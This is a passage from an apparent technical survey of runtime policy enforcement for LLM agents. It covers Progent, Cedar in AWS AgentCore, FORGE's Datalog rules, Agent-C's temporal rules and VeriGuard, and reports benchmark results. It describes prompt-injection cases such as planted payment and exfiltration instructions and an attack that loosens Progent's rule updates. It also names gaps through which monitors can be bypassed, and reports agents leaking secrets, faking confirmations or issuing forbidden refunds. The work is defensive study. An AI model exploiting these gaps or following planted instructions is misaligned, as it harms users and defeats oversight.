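forbid send_money when { not (amount <= 1000) }
  fallback return msg priority 1
allow send_money when { recipient == "APPLE-4471" }
  fallback return msg priority 1
allow get_recipient when { true }
  fallback return msg priority 1
```

Progent's conditions can compare values, look for an item in a list, match a text pattern, and combine tests with "and", "or" and "not". They can refer only to the arguments of the current call. They can express much less than AgentSpec's Python predicates, but they are simple enough for software to analyse.

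When the agent proposes a call, Progent sorts the rules for that tool by priority, placing forbid rules first among those of equal priority. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed, and if none hold, Progent refuses it. A reader can therefore predict the outcome from the rules alone, which is not always possible with AgentSpec. An allow rule can override a forbid rule if it has a higher priority, so a developer who wants an unconditional ban must give it the highest priority and make sure that no rule added later gets a higher one.

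When Progent refuses a tool call, it can end the run, ask the user what to do, or return a message to the agent in place of the tool's result. Shi and colleagues use the message by default. It explains why the call failed, suggests trying other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's original request. The agent can then continue its work, and if planted text has distracted it, the repeated request may bring it back to the user's task.

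Progent also includes two aids for people who write rules. A type checker finds mistakes such as treating a number as a list. An overlap analyser uses Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that determines whether any values can make a set of logical and arithmetical conditions true together. For two rules about the same tool with conditions $e$ and $e'$, the solver looks for arguments that satisfy

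$$e \wedge e'$$

The first two rules above both apply to some payments, such as one of 1,200 dollars to Apple. The rule writer gets a warning about this overlap and can confirm that the ban should take precedence.

### A payment request and an injected payment

In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple on the basis of past transactions. The agent doesn't know Apple's account number, so it calls `get_recipient`, which reads from a trusted source and can return only an account number. Progent then tightens the policy so that the agent can pay only that account, as in the rules above, where the account numbers and amounts are invented.

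The agent now proposes to send 99 dollars to APPLE-4471. The forbid rule doesn't apply because the amount is below 1,000 dollars. The conditions of the allow rule hold, so the bank pays.

Suppose that the description of an old transaction also contains a planted line telling whoever processes the account to send 900 dollars to account X-9032. The model treats this as part of its task and proposes the payment. The forbid rule doesn't apply to this call either, but the recipient doesn't match the allow rule, which covers only what the task requires, so Progent refuses the call by default. Progent doesn't need to read the planted line or recognise it as an attack.

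The same rules would allow a payment of 900 dollars to Apple, whoever asked for it, because they don't fix the exact amount. In Shi and colleagues' version, the policy is also permissive until `get_recipient` returns, so an injected payment might succeed if the agent read the planted line before the lookup. Forbidding all payments until the lookup returns would close this gap without interfering with the task.

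### Rules that a language model writes and updates

Progent keeps two sets of rules. Developers write generic rules, such as a ban on deleting databases, which stay fixed during a task. A language model writes the task-specific rules before the agent starts, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. If the user is honest, as Shi and colleagues assume, an attacker's text can reach the language model at this stage only through a malicious tool's description.

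Some permissions are impossible to predict from the request. In another example, an agent collects employees' hobbies from Slack messages and posts them on the company's website. One employee has answered with a link to a blog. The initial rules can't include the blog's address, so the policy has to change before the agent can open the blog.

Progent updates its rules in two steps. After a tool call, a model first decides whether the result could make an update necessary. It sees the call but not the result, so text in the result can't influence this decision. If so, the model gets the result and the current rules and writes new ones, which may be narrower or wider. Text planted in the result can then influence what the new rules allow.

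*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because an update based on hostile text may loosen the rules. A later revision of Progent checks updates with an SMT solver and asks the user to approve those that expand the agent's permissions. The user then has to judge whether an unfamiliar address is harmless. Shi and colleagues simulate two extremes: a careless user who approves every update, and a highly security-aware user who never allows payments to arbitrary recipients and rejects malicious addresses. Most real users probably fall somewhere in between, but the simulations don't show where.

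### The AgentDojo benchmark

Shi and colleagues' main test uses AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark that simulates four settings: a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel agency, and an office with e-mail, a calendar and files. Each test combines a user's task with an attacker's task. For example, the user might want a summary of unread e-mails, while the attacker wants calendar entries sent to an outside server. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, the attacker's text is placed in realistic content, such as the body of an e-mail. After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated environment to see whether, for instance, a message was sent or money was transferred, so the score doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

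*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and later descriptions count over 900 combinations. Researchers still use it. For instance, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on the four settings. *AgentDojo* acknowledges that its attacks are relatively simple. A low attack success rate therefore shows that a defence stops a known collection of attacks, but an attacker who knows the defence may do better.

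### Attack success with hand-written and model-written rules

The first version of the Progent paper reports results for rules written by people and for rules written by GPT-4o, which also controlled the agents on AgentDojo and ASB.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the task's restrictions | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o, no updates | 41.2% | 3.8% |
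| AgentDojo | GPT-4o, with updates | 41.2% | 2.2% |
| ASB | GPT-4o, with updates | 70.3% | 7.3% |
| ASB | People | 70.3% | 0% |

Agent Security Bench (ASB) lets the attacker add a malicious tool to the agent's set. The hand-written policy allowed only tools that the developers trusted, so the agent couldn't run the malicious one. GPT-4o had no information about which tools were trusted. Most of its failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

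In a third experiment, Shi and colleagues protected EHRAgent, which writes code to answer questions about health records. The attacker planted misleading examples in the agent's knowledge base to make the agent delete a database. A hand-written rule that blocked the deletion function and another dangerous function reduced successful attacks to zero. After a refusal, the agent could write new code that answered the original question.

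Both zeros follow from how the rules are built. The attacks consist of calling a particular tool, and the rules make that call impossible, so they are guaranteed to stop those attacks. These results don't measure how often developers would think to forbid the right tool, or whether they could list every trusted tool in a large system.

On AgentDojo, people wrote only general permissions for commonly used read-only tools. These rules blocked nothing, so the reduction in successful attacks came from the default refusal and GPT-4o's rules. The size of the reduction also depended on how easily attackers could mislead the agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent, only 7.2% of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.9% succeeded with it. A developer whose model already resists most injections should expect a much smaller gain than the headline result.

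### Effects on task completion and the cost of updates

Shi and colleagues report that agents using Progent completed about as many user tasks as agents without a defence, both with and without attacks. They compare Progent with a simpler method in which a model selects the tools for a task in advance and removes the rest. The simpler method stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate tasks, because whether a tool call should be allowed often depends on its arguments. If a task includes a payment, for example, the method has to keep the payment tool, and an attacker can then use it with a different account number.

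Updates mattered most for Slack, where they raised the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 61.9% to 90.5%. The initial rules had blocked calls that proved necessary only once the work was under way. In banking, updates reduced the attack success rate from 9.7% to 2.8% by narrowing rules that were initially too broad.

These improvements required a capable model to write the rules. Updates by Claude 3.7 Sonnet also helped, but updates by four other models (o3-mini, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) hardly improved task completion and substantially increased successful attacks. A developer with a weaker model would do better to keep the initial rules for the whole task.

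The researchers also attacked the update step by adding text that told the model to leave the policy unchanged or to permit the tools the attacker needed. The overall success rate rose to at most 4.0%, which they describe as a marginal increase. In banking, however, a generic request to permit the attacker's tools raised the rate from 2.8% to 12.5%, more than the 9.7% without any updates. This is a serious weakness that can't be seen in the average, because a successful attack in banking moves money. The later revision adds an automated attack search and again reports only marginal increases.

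That revision also leaves out two of AgentDojo's travel attacks, in which an attacker plants text to persuade the agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the information could just falsify it, which even a person couldn't detect. The exclusion fits their stated scope, but it removes a kind of attack that permission rules are bad at stopping.

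The rule check takes about 2 milliseconds per task. Writing and updating the rules automatically increases the average run from 4.50 to 13.25 seconds, including 7.20 seconds for updates. Hand-written rules avoid almost all of this delay.

### Cedar and proofs about policies

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for deciding who may do what in an application. Unlike Progent, it wasn't designed for language models. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids an action. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that each policy also specifies the principal (the person or program making the request), the action and the resource, and may add conditions. In an example to-do list application, one policy forbids interns from creating lists.

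Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a forbid policy that applies overrides every permit. Policies have no priority numbers, so adding a policy later cannot override an existing forbid policy.

If a policy causes an error when Cedar evaluates it, Cedar ignores that policy. Ignoring a permit is safe because it removes a reason to allow the request, but ignoring a forbid may let a permit allow a request that should have been denied. For example, suppose a policy forbids refunds by anyone whose department is "trainees". If a caller's record has no department and looking it up causes an error, the ban does not apply to that caller. Cedar has a validator that helps policy writers find mistakes before they use a policy.

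*Cedar* (2024) describes two kinds of mathematical assurance, the first of which concerns the language itself. Cedar's designers defined its behaviour in Lean, a programming language with a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof), and used Lean to prove important properties of the design. The working implementation is written in Rust, so the proofs cover it only to the extent that it behaves like the Lean model.

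The second kind concerns a particular set of policies. Software translates them into formulas for an SMT solver. The translation is sound, so a property that the solver proves really holds, and complete, so a counterexample is a request on which the policies really fail. It is also decidable, which means that a procedure exists that always reaches an answer. An administrator who has rewritten a policy set $A$ as $B$ can have the solver look for a request $r$ with

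$$A(r) \ne B(r)$$

where $A(r)$ and $B(r)$ are the decisions to permit or refuse. If no such request exists, the two sets grant exactly the same permissions. Testing could cover only some requests, while this proof covers all of them.

Amazon's own documentation contains a case where this would help. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool that only a user called John may use, for refunds of "$500 or less". In shortened form, the policy is:

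```
permit (principal is OAuthUser,
        action == Action::"process_refund",
        resource == Gateway::"refund-gateway")
when { principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
       context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The code refuses a refund of exactly 500 dollars, which the description allows. If someone also wrote the policy with "less than or equal to", the solver would find the difference and return a request for 500 dollars as an example. The solver can't determine which version the company wants. Without a second version or a separately stated requirement, it would have nothing to compare the original policy with.

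### Checking calls at Amazon's gateway

AWS uses Cedar to control tool calls in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Developers connect tools to a gateway, which checks each of the agent's requests against the Cedar policies before allowing or denying access to the tool. AWS made this control generally available on 3 March 2026, after a preview in December 2025 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, AWS, 2026).

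In the refund example, the policy can check the caller, the tool, the gateway and the amount in the call. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that every policy must fit a schema the service generates from the gateway's list of tools. The schema defines what a policy can refer to, so a misspelled tool name should fail validation before the policy takes effect.

Administrators can also describe a policy in ordinary language and have the service convert it to Cedar. A developer at the Japanese technology company Classmethod tried this during the preview (Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). He asked for order information to be viewable but not changeable, and the service produced a permit rule for viewing and a forbid rule for creating and updating. He found the feature convenient for first drafts but was unsure how much it could handle.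 Unlike Progent's updates, the conversion isn't exposed to text that the agent reads during a task, because it happens before the policy takes effect.

### A gateway compared with a hook

A hook like AgentSpec's runs in the same process as the agent, so it can use the user's request and the whole trace. It can also check tools that are functions in the program. But every agent needs its own hook, and if the agent can run arbitrary code in that process, a script might replace the function that performs the check. Progent's threat model excludes this by assuming that attackers can't modify the agent's internals.

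A gateway runs separately from the agent, so a security team can apply one policy to agents built with different frameworks and change it without touching their code. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* describes two roles, one that the gateway uses to evaluate policies and call tools, and one that administrators use to manage the gateway and its policies. If the agent has neither role and no other credentials for the refund system, even an attacker who fully controls the agent can't rewrite the policy and can issue refunds only through the gateway. This protection depends on complete mediation, meaning that every action must go through the gateway. AWS promises to check actions that do, so actions taken through a local shell or a direct connection to the refund system would escape the checks.

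The gateway has less information about the task. In the refund example, the policy uses John's identity and the amount, but not what John asked the agent to do. If planted text makes John's agent request a $400 refund, the call carries John's identity and meets every condition. Cedar correctly allows it under the policy because John may issue this refund, although he never asked for it. Progent's task-specific rules are meant to separate calls that serve John's request from calls that don't, but they require a language model to interpret that request.

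The later revision of Progent lets developers either wrap the tools inside their program or run Progent as a separate proxy between the agent and both the model and the tools. Shi and colleagues demonstrate the proxy with the existing agent systems OpenHands and AutoGen. Because the proxy also handles traffic to the model, it can read the user's request, which a gateway that handles only tool calls may never receive.

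### Harmful calls that the rules permit

Least privilege limits harm by removing calls the task doesn't need, so it offers little protection when the task needs the harmful call. Tsai and Bagdasaryan (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, give the example of deleting an e-mail. Whether the deletion is appropriate depends on the e-mail's content, whether the goal is to clear out junk or destroy sensitive messages, and whether the account is for work or private use. A rule that checks only the e-mail's ID number can't distinguish these cases.

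Rules about arguments can sometimes help. For example, the agent that e-mails contracts to a vendor might find a planted request for competitors' price lists. A rule that approves only the vendor's address would let the price lists through. A stricter Progent rule could stop this version of the attack by limiting attachments to the contract files. But if the agent copied the prices into the body of the message, the rule would have to check free text, and it would be very hard to write a pattern that matches every form a price list could take.

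AgentCore's policies can call a classifier for such judgements. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes how Amazon's content filter returns a score between 0 and 1, which the policy compares with a threshold. The classifier's errors then affect the gateway's decisions.

Progent and the gateway cannot block attacks that involve no tool call, such as planted text that makes the agent give its user false information in its final answer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that Progent cannot block attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as the excluded hotel attacks.

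Other harm builds up over several calls. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so ten refunds of 499 dollars all satisfy the policy for John, even if they go to the same customer within a minute. Lowering the limit would make each refund smaller but wouldn't restrict their number. The monitor would need a record of the previous nine refunds to refuse the tenth.

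## Rules that depend on earlier steps: Datalog and temporal logic

Some rules about confidential data also depend on what the agent did earlier. Suppose an agent writes a summary to a file and e-mails the file to an outside address. The e-mail is harmless if the agent has read only a public brochure, but it may leak the company's merger plans if the agent has read those too. The tool, recipient and file name are the same either way, so a rule that checks only the current call can't distinguish the two cases.

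AgentSpec leaves such questions to Python functions that search the trace, but a rule can also refer to the history directly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) records which messages, files and results each action may depend on, and uses rules that follow those links. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) records the order of the tool calls, and uses rules that require some calls to come before or after others.

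### Facts, rules and one verdict

Palumbo and colleagues call their monitor FORGE. Its policies are in Datalog, a language that computer scientists originally developed for querying databases. (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems*, which *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) cites, is the same paper under another title.)

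In their main example, a user asks for a summary of a vendor's document, which contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outsider. The run then continues as follows:

1. The user makes the request.
2. The agent calls a tool to read the vendor's document.
3. The tool returns the document, including the planted instruction.
4. The agent calls the tool again to read an internal file.
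5. The tool returns the file's confidential contents.
6. The agent proposes an e-mail to an outside address.

A Datalog fact is a statement about particular things. FORGE's record of this run includes these facts, among others:

```
UntrustedInput(3).   SensitiveInput(5).   ExternalSend(6).
DependsOn(4, 3).     DependsOn(5, 4).     DependsOn(6, 5).
```

A rule derives new facts from existing ones. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and":

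```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first rule marks event 3 as tainted, meaning untrusted text may have influenced it. The second rule is recursive, because "tainted" appears on both sides. Event 4 depends on event 3, so it is tainted too. Event 5 depends on event 4, and event 6 on event 5, so the taint reaches the e-mail. The third rule marks event 5 as carrying a secret, and the fourth passes this on to event 6. The e-mail is an external send that is both tainted and secret, so the last rule derives `Deny(6)` and FORGE blocks the e-mail. The same five rules work however many steps lie between the document and the e-mail.

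The rules can only combine existing events, so there are finitely many facts to derive and the derivation always ends. The software stops when it finds no new facts. If it has derived a denial, FORGE blocks the action, even if another rule allows it. If it has derived neither a denial nor a permission, the developer's default applies.

Datalog treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so the effect of a missing fact depends on the kind of rule. If FORGE failed to record that the e-mail depends on the confidential file, the ban above would not apply and the e-mail could go out. A rule can also deny a protected action when there is no approval:

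```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

Here, a missing record of the approval would block a legitimate action.

### Recording what an action depends on

FORGE wraps the functions through which a program calls its model and its tools. Each wrapper records the inputs and outputs as events and links them. A tool's result depends on the call that produced it, and a model's output depends on every message in the history sent to it. FORGE also wraps two common Python libraries for web requests, so it can check requests that a tool's code makes on its own. It can't check code that opens a raw network connection, so mediation is incomplete.

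Surplus links make bans stricter, but they can weaken rules that require an earlier step. Palumbo and colleagues accept them because they make the monitor stricter. One of their policies stops a coding agent from publishing its work with `git push` until a security scan has passed after every recent edit. In their demonstration, the agent wrote a search function with an SQL injection flaw, which lets a visitor insert database commands. FORGE blocked the push, the agent ran the scan, the scan failed, and the agent repaired the code. The published rule counts an edit as covered if the scan depends on it. Any later scan counts as depending on the edit, because the edit is in the model's history. If the scanner could run on a single folder, a scan of the wrong folder would satisfy the rule.

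When FORGE refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason and a suggestion. For the leaking e-mail, the reason is that the action depends on both untrusted and sensitive data, and the suggestion is not to e-mail external addresses. Rephrasing the e-mail wouldn't help because it would still depend on the same data. If a scan or approval is missing, the suggestion is to call a specific tool, and the agent can try the action again afterwards.

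### Experiments with FORGE

Palumbo and colleagues first tested a version of the vendor attack on an agent that used GPT-4.1 mini. The planted text was disguised as a system update and contained an instruction to forward top-secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". When the only safeguard was a prompt against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With rules like those above, it tried to send six external e-mails over five trials, and FORGE blocked all six. The agent also completed a harmless task in all five trials, but that task involved an e-mail to a colleague. The rule applies only to outside recipients, so the experiment couldn't have revealed false alarms.

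A larger experiment used τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 164 tasks four times. The agents had the company's rules in their prompts both with and without FORGE. FORGE added several dozen Datalog rules per company, such as a ban on booking checked bags that the customer didn't request.

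FORGE blocked 246 calls in 199 of the 1,968 trials, and the agents still completed the task in 160 of those 199. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. On the airline tasks where FORGE had blocked a call, it rose from 38.6% to 69.7%.

Results for individual models are less reliable. With FORGE, GPT-5.2 completed 62% of the airline tasks in all four attempts, up from 34% without it. But this rate also rose from 51.6% to 64.5% on tasks where FORGE had blocked nothing, so something other than blocking must explain part of the gain. Gemini's success rate on airline tasks fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

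The benchmark mainly scores whether the database ends up in the right state, so its success rates don't reflect every violation that FORGE prevents along the way. In 17 of the shop trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those trials still got full marks.

The researchers also tested FORGE on MALADE, a system of five agents that assesses drug side effects. One agent had to obtain approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. Without FORGE, it made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials, and with FORGE it made none. All 15 answers were correct with and without FORGE, which increased the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. Because the database is public, the experiment tested whether FORGE can enforce a procedure across several agents, not whether it can protect secrets.

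### Why dependency tracking blocks legitimate work

Any part of a language model's input can affect any part of its output, and a monitor outside the model can't determine which parts did. Searching for copied text would miss paraphrases and cases where a document influenced only a choice, such as whom to pay. FORGE therefore has to treat each output as dependent on everything in the model's history.

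This assumption is an over-approximation that includes all the real dependencies along with many that don't exist. Once an agent has read the vendor's document and the confidential file, every later external e-mail in that conversation counts as tainted and secret, even one that contains only the office's opening hours. A new request from the user doesn't clear these labels, because FORGE records each user message as depending on the previous message.

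Results on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent, show how much work this can block. Palumbo and colleagues used the benchmark to compare two policies on GPT-4o agents. One takes its rules from FIDES, a 2025 system that tracks which data is untrusted or confidential. That policy's main rule forbids any consequential tool call once untrusted content is in the model's history. The other, which they call the provenance policy, checks where the individual arguments of a call came from. All the agents in the table also had AgentDojo's simplest defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

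| Added defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the allowed tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The FIDES rules blocked at least one call in 287 of the 485 runs without an attack, and the agent completed its task in only 10 of those 287. Many ordinary tasks require the agent to act on something it has just read. For instance, if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the rules forbid the payment because the bill is untrusted.

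The low score applies only to the FIDES rules inside FORGE. The full FIDES system can also hide tool results from the model, which keeps untrusted text out of the history.

The provenance policy allows some calls despite the taint. The agent may send an e-mail if the address appears in the user's request or in a trusted record, and it may delete something only if the user asked for a deletion. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy checks the agent's choice against the largest file in the listing. Under an early version of this rule, the agent could delete that file, read the listing again, and then delete the second-largest file, which now counted as the largest. Palumbo and colleagues added another rule to prevent this.

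The exceptions also give up some protection. The user of the agent that e-mails contracts to a vendor has named the vendor, so these rules would probably also let competitors' price lists through. The policy also refused calls in 151 of the 485 runs without an attack. It stopped more attacks than selecting tools in advance, but completed fewer tasks, with or without an attack. A developer whose agent can do little damage might reasonably prefer the simpler method.

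With either FORGE policy, most of the attacks that the benchmark still counted as successful were attempts in which FORGE had blocked every harmful call. In the others, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE doesn't check. The percentages are not directly comparable with Progent's, because only 25.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence in the FORGE experiment, far fewer than in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

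Another way to reduce false alarms is to let sensitive data through after a check. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated this with a personal assistant split into four agents with separate memories. When a manager's agent asked whether Alex was free, the private agent drafted an answer that mentioned his doctor's appointments. A Datalog rule called a language model to check whether the draft explained why Alex was busy, and FORGE refused the draft. The private agent then rewrote the answer using only the rejected draft, leaving just the free and busy times. The useful answer gets through, but the privacy of the appointments now depends on a model's judgement. Later work by Solko-Breslin and colleagues extends Datalog to facts that are only probably true.

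### Temporal rules in Agent-C

Temporal logic describes the order of events, with operators for ideas such as "always", "eventually" and "before". Kamath and colleagues built a rule language of this kind into a monitor called Agent-C. It has five operators:

| Operator | Requirement |
|---|---|
| `Before` | Whenever the agent calls tool A, it must have called tool B earlier |
| `After` | Whenever the agent calls tool A, it must call tool B later |
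| `Seq` | The run must contain a call to A and a later call to B |
| `Forall` | Every call to A must meet a condition |
| `Exists` | The run must contain a call to A that meets a condition |

Developers can add conditions on the arguments and combine the operators with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "not `Seq`" can express Schneider's rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file.

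The following rule requires authentication before a refund. It adapts one that Kamath and colleagues wrote for looking up orders:

```
before(
  return_delivered_order_items(order_id = o), True,
  login: find_user_id_by_email(email = .*),
  state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(login) &&
  output(login) != "Error: user not found"
)
```

An earlier lookup by e-mail must have found a user, and that user must own the order. `output` refers to the result of the earlier call. `state` calls a function, supplied by the tool's developer, that reads the shop's database. Without the condition on ownership, a customer could log in as himself and return someone else's order. The rule translates into first-order logic as

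$$\forall t\,\big(\text{refund}(t) \Rightarrow \exists t' < t\,(\text{lookup}(t') \wedge \text{owner}(t) = \text{output}(t'))\big)$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the trace, and the formula leaves out the check for a failed lookup.

When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace $\tau$ and asks the SMT solver Z3 whether

$$\tau \wedge \Psi$$

is satisfiable, where $\Psi$ stands for all the rules. In other words, the solver determines whether the run could still continue in a way that obeys them. If the agent proposes a refund without an earlier lookup, no later step can change the past, so the formula is unsatisfiable and Agent-C rejects the call. This is the same test as in Schneider's definition of a safety property.

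An `After` rule can require the agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent may still close it later. If the agent tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C can record that the run ended in error, but the file stays open. Kamath and colleagues prove that after every call Agent-C releases, the run can still obey the rules, and that every run that ends normally has obeyed them. The second proof doesn't cover runs that end in error. Ligatti and colleagues had found a similar limit on what monitors can do about resources that a program never closes.

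### Checking a call while the model writes it

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If developers run the model themselves, Agent-C can use these probabilities to control how the model writes a tool call. The model writes the tool's name, then the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number, Agent-C deletes only that argument and the model rewrites it. Z3 then checks the complete call against the rules. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes the whole call and the model writes another.

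Companies that offer models over the internet usually don't provide all these probabilities, so Agent-C has to discard the output of their models and send the whole input again. If the model hasn't produced an acceptable call after a set number of attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's input.

The two methods enforce the rules equally well, since no call reaches a tool until Z3 accepts it. Deleting part of the output mainly saves computation. With the small model Qwen3-8B, it reduced the output from 599.62 to 359.07 tokens per use of the agent on shop tasks. The agent also completed 42.11% of the tasks instead of 36.52%.

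### Results for customer service

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. They count a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy. The table shows this measure for three of the five models.

| Model and setting | No monitor | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 25.52% | 37.39% | 53.31% |
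| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.33% | 38.67% | 35.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.52% | not tested | 80.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.00% | not tested | 43.54% |
| GPT-5, shop | 71.01% | not tested | 73.62% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.00% | not tested | 42.84% |

Agents using Agent-C obeyed the policy in 100% of runs by design, because Agent-C blocked every call that would have broken its rules. The task results are more informative and suggest that a weaker model benefits most, while a strong model gains a few percentage points.

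The comparison with AgentSpec is harder to interpret. With AgentSpec, Qwen3-32B obeyed the policy in only 84.06% of the shop runs, and Kamath and colleagues report that agents sometimes acted before authenticating the customer. But AgentSpec's Python predicates can search the trace for an earlier authentication, so the gap may come partly from the rules Kamath and colleagues wrote rather than from a limit of AgentSpec.

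The researchers also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 shop tasks (29.41%). For example, it tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account although he had paid by credit card. With Agent-C, no agent carried out a harmful request.

The rule that stopped the PayPal refund also shows how a formal rule can differ from the policy behind it. The shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains `gift_card`, without checking whose card it is. Unless the refund tool checks ownership itself, a customer could send the refund to a stranger's card.

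### What each approach can express and what it costs

For a single agent, the two approaches often give the same verdict. FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on everything in its history, so "depends on" means almost the same as "comes after". The verdicts can differ when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent reads confidential merger plans, and then another, which has had no contact with the first, e-mails a brochure. A rule about order, applied to a single list of both agents' calls, would block the e-mail because it comes after the read. FORGE finds no link between the two events and allows the e-mail.

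Agent-C can express duties that remain open until the end of a run, such as closing a file. FORGE can only rule on the action the agent is currently attempting, so it enforces a required step by blocking a later action, as when it blocks a push until a scan has run. Datalog rules in FORGE can add up numbers, whereas Agent-C's language has no operator for adding up earlier calls. One of Palumbo and colleagues' policies blocks further edits once the agent has changed more than 1,000 lines without a scan. A similar rule could limit the total amount of John's refunds in one session. A per-minute limit would be harder to write because the rule writer would have to handle the time stamps by hand.

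Both systems can count an action as confirmed when the customer hasn't agreed to it. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records that the customer has agreed. If the model calls it without asking the customer, the rule still counts the action as confirmed. FORGE looks for the confirmation in the customer's own messages, which is harder for the model to fake. But in the airline policy, a confirmation anywhere in the conversation is enough, so a customer's agreement to one booking also counts for the next.

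With 32 agents running at once, the median check in FORGE took 0.72 milliseconds, and the average airline task took 70.7 seconds instead of 67.1. On AgentDojo, where the provenance policy refused many calls, the average run lengthened from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary customer service task from 333 to 480 seconds, compared with 409 for AgentSpec. These experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show that Datalog itself is faster. However, Datalog derivations always end, which first-order logic doesn't guarantee in general, so Kamath and colleagues limited Z3 to two minutes. If Z3 finds no answer by then, Agent-C rejects the call, which is safe but may block legitimate work.

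Writing the rules takes considerable effort in both systems, and both research teams tried having a language model do it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy for Agent-C, and Qwen3-8B then completed the same number of tasks as with the hand-written rules. Palumbo and colleagues had the airline policy translated ten times, which better shows how much the results vary. They revised each version until it agreed with a language model's judgement on every recorded decision. The hand-written policy allowed all 15 test runs to be completed, but only three of the ten revised translations did.

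Most of the analysed failures came from a misreading of the cancellation policy. The airline requires an acceptable reason only when the customer relies on travel insurance, but the translated rules required one for every cancellation. The recorded runs contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which broke the policy, so even a rule that banned cancellations altogether would have passed the check.

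## VeriGuard: policies written by a language model and proved before use

A language model can write a policy in seconds, but the policy can look plausible and still miss cases, as o1's rules for AgentSpec did. Testing finds only the mistakes that the tests trigger. A program verifier analyses code without running it and can prove that the code meets a stated requirement for every possible input. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich et al., 2025), a language model writes both the policy and the formal requirement, and a verifier must accept the policy before a monitor uses it.

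### From a request to a proved function

The user makes a request in ordinary language, such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses", and supplies a description of the agent. VeriGuard then works through five steps:

1. A model drafts the policy as a Python function that returns a verdict and a reason. It also lists the values the function needs, such as the recipients of an e-mail.
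2. The model restates the request as if-then statements that cover both allowed and refused actions.
3. The model searches these statements for ambiguities, counterexamples and logical errors. A further prompt settles each open point and produces a final list of requirements.
4. The model writes tests for the function, including edge cases such as empty strings and negative numbers. If a test fails, the model gets the error message and corrects the function.
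5. The model translates the statements into formal conditions and adds them to the function. The verifier then tries to prove that the code meets them, and if it fails, the model revises the code.

The verifier is ETH Zurich's *Nagini*, which checks Python programs whose variables have declared types. VeriGuard's functions take a dictionary of values, but a simplified policy for the e-mail request could look like this:

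```python
def policy(company: int, outside: int) -> bool:
    Requires(company >= 0 and outside >= 0)
    Requires(company + outside > 0)
    Ensures(Implies(outside > 0, not Result()))
    return outside == 0
```

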